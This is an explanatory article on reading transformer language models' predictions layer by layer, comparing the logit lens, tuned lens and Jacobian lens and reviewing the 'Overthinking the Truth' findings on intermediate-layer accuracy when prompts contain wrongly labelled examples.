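# Reading language models' predictions layer by layer: the tuned lens and "Overthinking the Truth"

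## How can a prediction be read from the middle of a language model?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, and a user sees only the last layer's output. Two papers examined the earlier layers. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a small add-on for each layer that turns the layer's output into a prediction. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used an older and simpler tool, the logit lens, on models whose prompts contained wrongly labelled examples. They found that the models often classified better at intermediate layers than at the last one.

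### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token in the text, the model holds a vector called the hidden state, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. At the start, the vector encodes little more than which token it stands for. By the last of the 48 layers, it encodes a prediction of the next token.

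Two kinds of component do the work inside a layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's hidden state separately, without looking at the others. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the steps out: the layer adds the attention output to the hidden state, and the MLP reads the sum and adds an output of its own. With both contributions lumped together as F, layer ℓ does this:

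$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Each layer therefore adds an update to the hidden state rather than replacing it, though an update can cancel something an earlier layer added. Researchers also call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

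A language model can also classify text by predicting the next token. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, such as film reviews each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then adds a new review without a label. The token the model predicts next is its answer. The worked examples, called demonstrations, set the task without changing the model's weights. With such a prompt, a next-token prediction from a middle layer is an intermediate classification, so it can be judged right or wrong.

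### The logit lens

Since layers only add, the final hidden state equals the hidden state at any earlier layer plus everything the later layers contribute:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)$$

Now set the whole sum to zero, as if the later layers had nothing to say. The final hidden state is then just the intermediate one, and the model's own output step applies to it directly:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

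Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the final normalisation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed this shortcut in 2020. It needs access to the model's internals but no training. Softmax turns the scores into a latent prediction for layer ℓ, and the latent predictions from the first layer to the last form a prediction trajectory.

In an early demonstration, the largest GPT-2 processed the abstract that announced GPT-3, which describes "an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters". After the fragment "aut", an early guess for the next token is "oreceptor", and later layers settle on the correct "oregressive". After "175", an intermediate guess is "million", which later layers replace with a comma, also wrong. The guesses therefore lead to the model's own output, which may not be correct. Across the passage, the first few layers sometimes decode to nonsense,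 the next ones give words of about the right kind, and by the middle layers the model's final prediction usually ranks near the top. The layer at which the final prediction emerges varies a lot from token to token. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 gets the second "plasma" right only in its last layers.

It is a little surprising that the unembedding can decode hidden states from the middle of the model. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer without losing information, and the unembedding would then be unable to decode the intermediate ones. Nostalgebraist's explanation is that adding updates to a running sum makes it easy for a direction to keep its meaning from one layer to the next, and that the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

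### Does each layer refine a running guess?

Trajectories like these suggest that a transformer makes a rough guess early and improves it layer by layer. There is a mathematical reason to expect something of the kind, which Jastrzębski and colleagues gave in 2017 for image classifiers with the same additive structure. Write 𝓛(h) for the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, when the output step acts on hidden state h. To a first approximation,

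$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} \left\langle F_j(h_j), \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j} \right\rangle$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the total, so it tends to produce updates that point against the gradient.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and 32 layers, using roughly 16 million tokens of text. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. At every layer, the similarity between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. The values never exceeded 0.05 in size, but chance would make them far smaller. Among random vectors with the same 8.4 million dimensions, the fifth percentile was about −0.0006. The updates therefore almost certainly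 tend to point against the gradient, but this tendency describes little of what a layer writes. Even at a cosine of −0.05, the gradient direction accounts for only 0.25% of the update's squared length. To first order, the rest doesn't change the loss at that point, though later layers or later tokens may use it.

They also deleted layers one at a time, and only the first was crucial. Deleting any other barely raised the loss, which suggests that later layers don't depend on the exact output of the one before. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger version of the experiment on GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, and also swapped neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Interventions on the first layer were again catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Lad and colleagues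 regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, which would explain why the models fail without it. They also suggest that the middle layers may be robust because a network with additive connections behaves like a collection of shallow networks that vote, so losing one changes little. Deletion experiments alone can't distinguish this from layers refining a prediction step by step.

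The first half of the network fits the picture less well than the second. When Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens to their models, they saw very little progress towards the final prediction until about halfway through the layers. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model from Meta, where the logit lens output starts to approach the final distribution around the middle. They also found evidence without decoding, although most of it comes from only ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the computations for later tokens, but skipping one in the second half hardly affected them. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, and the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

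Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the predictions read from early layers are mostly common words. When they decoded Pythia 6.9B with the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer came from the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of those early predictions, and Llama 3 8B behaved similarly. A model that has not yet gathered any context can hardly do better than predict a common word such as "the". However, a trained decoder would also learn to output common words when the hidden state gives it no useful information. Gupta and colleagues report tests on the lens itself to confirm that their results reflect what the early layers contain.

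A more serious limit is that hidden states also hold much that isn't a guess about the next token. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", a related lens decoded "orange" across a range of layers, and decoded the next piece of the word only in the final layers. So "running guess" describes the late layers fairly well, but the middle layers only partly. A lens that outputs next-token predictions will produce one from any hidden state, even if that state mainly holds something else.

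### Where the logit lens breaks down

The logit lens gives sensible trajectories on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues got implausible output from BLOOM, GPT-Neo and OPT 125M. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the lens put very high probability on the input token at many layers and positions. This is probably because the hidden state still carries the identity of the current token, and applying the unembedding, which the model uses only at the end, makes that information look like a prediction that the token will repeat.

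A second fault shows up in averages. Take the model's final next-token distributions over a great many contexts and average them into a single distribution p over the vocabulary. Do the same with the logit lens output at layer ℓ to get q. The bias of the lens at that layer is the KL divergence from one to the other:

$$\text{bias}_\ell = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

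The bias is zero when the lens favours each token exactly as often as the model does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues measured a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the averaged lens output is typically 16 to 32 times too low for the tokens the model favours. The same measure between the final outputs of two different Pythia models was only 0.0068 bits.

A bias of this size makes it hard to treat the decoded distribution as the model's provisional prediction. An early prediction can be vague, or wrong in any single case, but if it is reasonable, its errors should cancel over many contexts. If the lens rates some token too high in nearly every context, and later layers nearly always correct it, the fault probably lies in the decoding. The derivation shows how this can happen. The logit lens sets the later layers' updates to zero, which does little harm if they average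 to zero. But if those layers always add roughly the same vector, the lens leaves it out every time. According to the documentation for *Tuned Lens*, the method's software library from FAR and EleutherAI, representations may also be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. The tuned lens addresses this by applying a trained correction for each layer before the output step.

The logit lens is still used. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as reasonable in late layers and "quite useful in practice", but less reliable in early layers. The lens's reliability matters for the overthinking study, which relied on it.

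### The two papers, and a word with two meanings

Halawi and Denain are equal first authors of *Overthinking the Truth*, and Steinhardt is the last author; all three were at UC Berkeley. The tuned lens paper has eight authors, with Nora Belrose first and Halawi and Steinhardt among the others. The work came mainly out of EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-Neo and Pythia, and FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit. Both organizations credit the original idea for the tuned lens to Igor Ostrovsky and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI.

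The overthinking study was done before the tuned lens paper but made public after it. The tuned lens paper came out in March 2023. It cited the overthinking study as a conference submission under review, and repeated one of its experiments with BLOOM and GPT-Neo models that the logit lens did not work on. Halawi and colleagues posted *Overthinking the Truth* to the preprint server arXiv that July, and described the tuned lens as follow-up work. Their paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024.

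Halawi and colleagues took the word "overthinking" from *Shallow-Deep Networks*, a study of image classifiers by Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018). Kaya and colleagues attached six small trained classifiers at different depths of a network, and said that the network overthinks an image when one of them already has the right answer. Usually this only wastes computation, but it is destructive when the final layer then gets the image wrong. Such cases accounted for up to about half of all errors, though this figure is less striking than it sounds because six classifiers give every image six chances of an early correct answer. With the original weights frozen, only one of the four networks they tested on a set of small photographs had an internal classifier more accurate overall than the final one, by 59.3% to 58.6%. Halawi and colleagues look for this stronger effect, in which a single intermediate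 layer is more accurate than the final layer across a whole set of questions.

In work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, "overthinking" has since come to mean needless length. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), for example, use it for "redundant reasoning steps" in *The First Impression Problem*. Those steps can take up hundreds or thousands of written tokens, whereas the overthinking that Halawi and colleagues study happens between the layers while the model computes a single token.

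## How does the tuned lens work, and does it show what the model computes?

The logit lens treats the later layers as if they added nothing. The tuned lens is trained on data to estimate the part of their contribution that is consistent across inputs.

### An offset and a matrix

Belrose and colleagues build the method in two steps. The first puts back what the later layers add on average, in the form of a learned vector b, the offset:

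$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The offset is the same for every input, so it can't help when a layer stores information along different directions from the ones the unembedding expects. To look for such drift, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how the coordinates of the hidden state vary together. In Pythia 12B, the matrices grow less alike the further apart two layers are. This is hard to see at first, because layer 4 introduces two coordinates with such large variance that they dominate the comparison, but the drift is smooth once those two are out of the way. The second step therefore multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A:

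$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix and the offset together are the translator for layer ℓ.

A toy model shows why the matrix matters. Its vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" and "dog", and its hidden state has two coordinates. Leave out the normalisation, and let the unembedding use the first coordinate as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". In some context the final hidden state is (2, 0), so the model predicts "cat" with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. A middle layer already holds this evidence, but with the coordinates swapped: h = (0, 2). The logit lens gives "dog" 88%. A translator with no offset and the matrix

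$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), which gives "cat" 88%. An offset alone could not do this. Adding (2, −2) repairs this context, but when the model is going to predict "dog", the middle layer holds (2, 0), and the same offset turns that into (4, −2), which is over 99% "cat".

### Why the target is the model's own output

Training adjusts each translator to bring its output as close as possible to the model's final distribution p, averaged over a large amount of text:

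$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big) \right]$$

In the toy model, this divergence is 2.2 bits for the logit lens and zero for the translator that swaps the coordinates.

Each translator is trained to match the model's final output, not the true next token. A decoder trained on the true next token can learn to work it out from information that the model holds but never uses, and its success would then tell us about the decoder rather than the model. A translator trained to copy the model's output, including its mistakes, gains nothing by being more accurate than the model. So when a middle layer decodes to a better answer than the last layer gives, as in overthinking, the lens can't have learned that from being trained on correct answers. The drawback, which is behind much of the later criticism, is that this target also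 rewards a translator for predicting what later layers will do, even if the layer it decodes hasn't got that far.

Training a tuned lens takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues could train translators for all of a model's layers in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. The model's own weights stay fixed, and each translator starts as the identity map, so the lens initially matches the logit lens. Training then runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The lens reuses the model's unembedding, which leaves far fewer parameters to train. For the largest GPT-2, a translator's matrix has 2.6 million numbers, while a new unembedding would need about 80 million per layer. When Belrose and colleagues tried training new unembeddings, these needed more steps and larger batches, and often predicted worse.

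### Accuracy and transfer

Prediction quality is usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its results varied less from model to model. It also gave sensible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed, and its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was much lower than the logit lens's. This is good evidence that the training works, but low perplexity and low bias are close to what the lens is trained to achieve.

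The transfer results are more informative, because the translators weren't trained to transfer. Belrose and colleagues applied each Pythia 12B translator to the other layers and measured how much the loss rose. It rose little for nearby layers and more for layers whose covariance matrices were less alike (rank correlation −0.78), which supports the idea that the translators correct for drift. They also applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. On general text, the LLaMA translators were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than translators trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of conversations with an assistant, there was no difference. So, at least for this pair of models, the further training hardly changed the representations that the lens uses.

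### Two causal tests

A decoder can predict a model's output well from features that only correlate with the ones the model uses. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran two tests in which they altered hidden states and compared the changes in the lens's predictions with the changes in the model's output.

Causal basis extraction looks for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens. To erase a direction v, it replaces the hidden state's component along v with that component's average over the dataset. (Setting it to zero could push the model into states it never normally reaches.) The influence of v on a function f, such as the lens, is the average change in output:

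$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\big) \right]$$

Here r(h, v) is the hidden state after the erasure. The algorithm finds the direction with the greatest influence, then repeatedly finds the most influential direction at right angles to those already found. Belrose and colleagues then erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between influence on the lens and influence on the model was 0.89. They found no direction with a large influence on the lens and little on the model, so the lens was not relying on features that the model doesn't use. But influence measures only the size of an effect, so a direction could have a similar influence on both while pushing the lens towards one word and the model towards another.

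Stimulus-response alignment checks for that. At each layer of Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the hidden state's values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different, randomly chosen text. They measured how the lens output changed (the stimulus) and how the model's final output changed (the response), then compared the two changes using a form of cosine similarity that gives more weight to tokens the model assigns higher probability. Alignment was higher in later layers, and higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. The tuned lens's advantage was modest, and Pythia 160M is a very small model.

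Neither test shows whether the model has already computed the word that the lens outputs. Suppose a model is prompted for the capital of the country that makes champagne. A middle layer holds "France", and later layers use it to get "Paris". A lens that outputs "Paris" at the middle layer would pass both tests, because a change to the "France" direction would alter the lens output and the model's answer in the same way. The tests show that the lens draws on information the model uses, but not what the model has done with that information by that layer.

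### Are the early guesses the model's or the lens's?

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to measure how hard a question is for a model. They defined prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing, and compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to the same question. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven multiple-choice tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. It was stronger than with the logit lens on eight of them. The logit lens did better on MNLI (0.44 against 0.40) and RTE (0.35 against 0.16), which both test whether one sentence follows from another, and on WinoGrande (0.54 against 0.52), which tests what a pronoun or blank refers to.

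Gupta and colleagues also find that easy predictions appear early. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when the model's final prediction is a determiner such as "the", the lens ranks that word first from around layer 5 on average, but it doesn't rank nouns, verbs and adjectives first until about layer 20. They relate this to their finding that early-layer predictions are mostly very common words. Both findings depend on the lens showing what those layers contain rather than its own default guess.

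They tested this in two ways. First, they averaged the probability that the lens gives each token at each layer, and it matched the average at the final layer. So the lens doesn't give common words too much probability overall. But a lens that ignored its input and always output the model's average distribution would also pass this test. The second test gives stronger evidence. They retrained the lens with the token "the" counting for a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers.

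Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests the opposite. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. Without its offset, the lens gave almost the same output as the logit lens, so its advantage in those layers came almost entirely from the offset, a vector that is the same for every input. If this also holds for Pythia and Llama, the early "guesses" come largely from the offset, and common words would appear early whatever the layer represented. Gupta and colleagues used different models, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Removing the offset from their lenses would directly test whether it explains the early guesses.

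Their evidence about later layers is stronger, because part of it doesn't use a lens. They gave models four worked examples followed by a question with fixed answer options, such as A to D or "positive" and "negative". In the tuned lens's readings, the valid options rise to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and the model selects one of them in the rest. To check this without a lens, they took the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question and copied it into the same layer of a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, since the remaining layers could still gather the options from the prompt. When they copied it at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

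The lens predicted the depth of this switch well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. It failed on Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked near the top although it was not an option. On the sentiment task, Pythia 6.9B favoured "positive" on average all the way to the last layer. An early preference for a label may therefore reflect a bias towards that word rather than the content of the text, which complicates using intermediate predictions as classifications.

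### Answers that the lenses miss

A lens can also fail to find information that is there. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made function vectors by averaging a model's hidden states over prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracting the average over prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the hidden state of a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked although the logit lens almost never had the answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. The most striking gap was for capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding a vector at an early layer gave 88% correct answers and the logit lens never got above 5.6%.

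Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Nadaf took the main lens readings from prompts without the vector, where the model may not have been about to give the answer. With the vector added, the best reading for capitals in Llama was still only 7.8%. But steering counted as a success if the answer appeared within five generated tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next token.

Nadaf also tried a version of the tuned lens, and 13 of the 14 gaps in that check remained. This is weak evidence about the method of Belrose and colleagues, because Nadaf's translators were more limited and had a different training target. They were diagonal, so they could stretch and shift each coordinate but not mix coordinates, and they could not have swapped the two coordinates in the toy example. Nadaf also trained them to reproduce the final hidden state rather than the final prediction, using squared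 error as the loss.

A small nonlinear network trained on the correct answers did recover them in five of the ten cases. When the task was to name a word's first letter in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the network's top ten guesses included the answer 91% of the time, compared with 8% for either lens and 35% for a control network trained on shuffled answers. So information may be present even when a lens doesn't find it. But because the network learned from correct answers, it may compute things that the model itself does not. The shuffled control guards against memorised answers and lucky guesses, but it doesn't rule out this extra computation.

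### A derivative in place of a trained map

The most direct challenge to the tuned lens comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Its Jacobian lens replaces the trained matrix with an average derivative:

$$J_\ell = \underset{s \ge t}{\operatorname{mean}}\; \frac{\partial h_L^{(s)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}$$

A very small change to the hidden state of token t at layer ℓ changes the final hidden state at token s, which is either t or any later token. J_ℓ is the average of this effect over tokens and over a thousand passages of text. The lens then applies the usual output step to J_ℓ h_ℓ.

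In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why this should behave differently. A fitted map learns what usually accompanies a hidden state at the end of the network, including whatever the later layers work out from it. The derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing, so it should reflect what the hidden state contains now. In the champagne example, a fitted map could learn to output "Paris", while the derivative should favour "France".

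To test this, the Anthropic team assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The sets covered multi-step questions, word associations, translation, the order of arithmetic operations, rhyme in poetry and typos. For each prompt, they chose one token position and checked how high each lens ranked the concept at any layer. They summarised the ranks in a score that is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first.

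The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. In one multi-step example, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. For multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing either other lens's direction. In all three sizes of model tested, swapping one concept for another also changed the answer to match more often when using the Jacobian lens's directions.

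When the team scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens therefore does well at the task Belrose and colleagues trained it for, but the comparison casts doubt on reading its output as what the model is computing at that layer. When the tuned lens shows "red" at 38% depth, the hidden state contains enough information to predict "red", but the model may still be using "Mars" in its computation.

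The comparison somewhat favors the Jacobian lens. The associations and poetry prompts test the lenses at a full stop and a line break, where the next token carries little information, so a lens for next-token predictions was bound to do badly. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on all later tokens, which the tuned lens's training leaves out. Nanda points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single token only mildly outperform the logit lens in these tests, so including later tokens may matter more than the switch from fitting to derivatives. Testing a tuned lens trained on later tokens as well would distinguish the two explanations.

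There is still little independent evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, repeats the criticism that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps, but cites only Anthropic's results for it. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the tuned lens paper, is one of the survey's senior advisors. The survey adds that the Jacobian lens also has limits, since it can identify only single-token concepts and gives mostly noise in early layers.

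Nanda reports replicating the core claims about the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and finds Anthropic's comparison of the lenses persuasive, but describes no new test of the tuned lens. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers changed the output more than swapping the final answer did, which suggests that the model had not reached the answer yet. The replication was less clear-cut on this point, because the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the Qwen prompts. In an informal test on the two smallest GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million parameters, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at nearly every layer, and did worse on later tokens too. The next-token result agrees with Anthropic's own finding, and the test did not look for intermediate concepts.

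## What happens layer by layer when a model is shown wrong examples?

A lens is easier to use for classification with a fixed set of labels than for finding a hidden intermediate concept, because it only has to show which of a few label words the hidden state makes most likely. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens this way to find the layers at which wrong examples in a prompt begin to lower accuracy.

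### The experiment

Halawi and colleagues tested eleven models. Three were GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), and three more were versions of these with further training to follow instructions. The rest were four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 2 7B. The fourteen datasets covered sentiment, hate speech and opinions in tweets, paraphrase, whether one sentence follows from another, and topic. A toy dataset called Unnatural asks whether something is a plant or vegetable, a sport or an animal. With permuted labels, a prompt in its format looks like this:

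```
onions: sport
hockey: animal
horse: plant/vegetable
beet:
```

The right answer is "plant/vegetable", but a model that copies the pattern will answer "sport". "Animal" would be a different kind of mistake, so with three or more labels, we can tell from the errors whether a model is imitating or merely confused. Halawi and colleagues also tested two milder versions. One gave every example a random label, and the other kept the correct labels for half the examples and permuted the rest. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 sequences of up to 40 demonstrations (20 for GPT-2 XL, which can't take such long prompts).

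Raw accuracy would be a poor measure here, because models often prefer one label whatever the text. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability between 60% and 90% for every input. On a balanced two-way task it would always answer "True" and score 50%, even if the higher probabilities all went to the right inputs. Calibrated accuracy corrects for this. An input x with true label y counts as correct if the model gives y more probability than it gives y on most other inputs. With c classes, the condition is

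$$p(y \mid x) > Q_{(c-1)/c}\big(p(y)\big)$$

where Q is the quantile of that label's probability over the dataset. For two classes this is the median, and for three it is the value that only a third of the inputs exceed.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy over the fourteen datasets was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted ones, about the same as blind guessing (37%). Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points and half-correct labels by 12. At least part of the loss with permuted labels came from imitation, because on the datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the permuted label increasingly often as the examples accumulated, and by 40 demonstrations it did so about twice as often as with none.

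### Where the accuracies diverge

In the first half of GPT-J's 28 layers, accuracy follows much the same course whether the examples are right or wrong. After that, it keeps rising with correct examples but falls with permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the point where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J this happens between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The critical layers are around layer 9 in Pythia 6.9B and layers 13 to 17 in Llama 2 7B, which both have 32 layers.

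If accuracy falls after the critical layer, a model that stops earlier should do better. Decoding GPT-J at layer 16 did beat the full model on all but one dataset. The averages over the fourteen datasets, in per cent, show how much this gains and what it costs when the examples are correct:

| Model | Last layer kept | Permuted labels: full model | Permuted labels: stopped early | Correct labels: full model | Correct labels: stopped early |
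|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. GPT-J's gain of 10.3 points is far outside that range and recovers more than a third of what the permuted labels cost. GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 is within error, and GPT-2 XL's 2.7 is not convincing on its own. The changes under correct labels are small in all three models. (Removing only the late attention heads helps GPT-J almost as much as removing whole layers.)

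Halawi and colleagues write that model size doesn't seem to affect overthinking. They find some overthinking in all eleven models, but its strength varies a great deal. It is clear in Llama 2 7B, where stopping at layer 19 beat the full model on all sixteen tasks, including two toy ones. In four of the other models, including Pythia 12B, stopping early won on only eleven of the sixteen tasks, and a fair coin flipped sixteen times would land heads at least that often about one time in ten.

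### Could something else explain the gain?

The exit layer seems to have been chosen by looking at the results, which is the most obvious reason to doubt the gains from stopping early. It ranges from layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B to layer 36 in GPT-2 XL, but it is layer 7 in the instruction-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has the same architecture. "Overthinking the Truth" also uses different layers in different comparisons for both GPT-2 XL (30 and 36) and GPT-NeoX (32 and 27). With dozens of layers to choose from, one will look slightly better by luck, and this could easily explain GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points. Luck is a poor explanation for GPT-J's average gain of ten points, which comes from using one layer across fourteen datasets. Using early stopping in practice would still require choosing the layer on one set of tasks and testing it on another.

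Calibration makes the pattern cleaner but isn't its only source. It uses the label probabilities for a whole dataset, which aren't available when a model answers a single question. It also ignores whether the label is a likely next token, and in early layers it often isn't. When Halawi and colleagues repeated the GPT-J analysis without calibration, accuracy in the early layers became much noisier and sometimes fell to chance, but stopping early still beat the full model on a majority of datasets.

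The wording of the prompt matters more. Halawi and colleagues tried fifteen formats for SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. With wrong labels, accuracy rose and then fell through the layers in ten of them. Four didn't show this pattern, and one gave poor results even with correct labels. The ten formats with the rise and fall all use "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels, while the four without it use "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or star ratings of 0 and 5. A word like "good" fits a favourable review even without instructions, but "Yes" only makes sense once the model has worked out the question. This may be why the middle layers get the first kind right despite the wrong examples. It can't be a general rule, though, because several of the other datasets use "True" and "False" or "yes" and "no", and GPT-J still did better on nearly all of them when stopped early.

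A deeper objection is that the "wrong" answers may be right, since someone who consistently labels plants as "sport" may want the model to do the same. On that view, the late layers have correctly learned a new meaning for the labels, and the middle layers have not yet learned it. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" in SST-2 with "A" and "B". If the model treated labels as arbitrary symbols, the two versions should give the same curves. But with wrong examples, the middle layers scored above chance only when the labels were the real words, so the meaning of those words evidently matters there. The test is less informative about the late layers, which could still be learning a relabelling.

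The results with random labels are a better answer to the objection, because random labels contain no rule to learn and stopping early still beat the full model's average accuracy. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) adds evidence that newer models don't simply adopt the swapped meaning. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was given eight film reviews with reversed labels, its accuracy on SST-2 dropped from 92.5% to 47.4%. It would have dropped towards zero if the model had learned the reversal. On news articles with four possible topics, the model chose the right topic 44% of the time and the demonstrated wrong one 21% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, it chose a topic that was neither correct nor demonstrated. So with only eight examples, much of the lost accuracy can come from confusion rather than from learning the wrong labels.

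Late layers sometimes make predictions worse even without wrong examples. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets in every model even when all the labels were correct. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens on models counting the characters in a word and found that late layers suppressed the correct count. A simple shortcut gives a wrong count, and the final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30% in a Qwen model and 7% in a Llama model. Some of the gain from stopping early after wrong examples could therefore come from a general weakness of late layers. In GPT-J the effect looks specific to wrong labels, since stopping at layer 16 gains 10.3 points with permuted labels and loses 1.5 with correct ones. In GPT-NeoX stopping early gains 0.9 points with permuted labels and 0.5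 with correct ones, which gives no sign of an effect specific to wrong labels.

### The same experiment with the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and the GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, where the logit lens fails. They show the results for SICK, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With wrong examples, accuracy in all three models peaked at about 40 to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance (33%) by the last layer. They report that most models and tasks had some layer that beat the final one, although this again means choosing the best layer after seeing the results.

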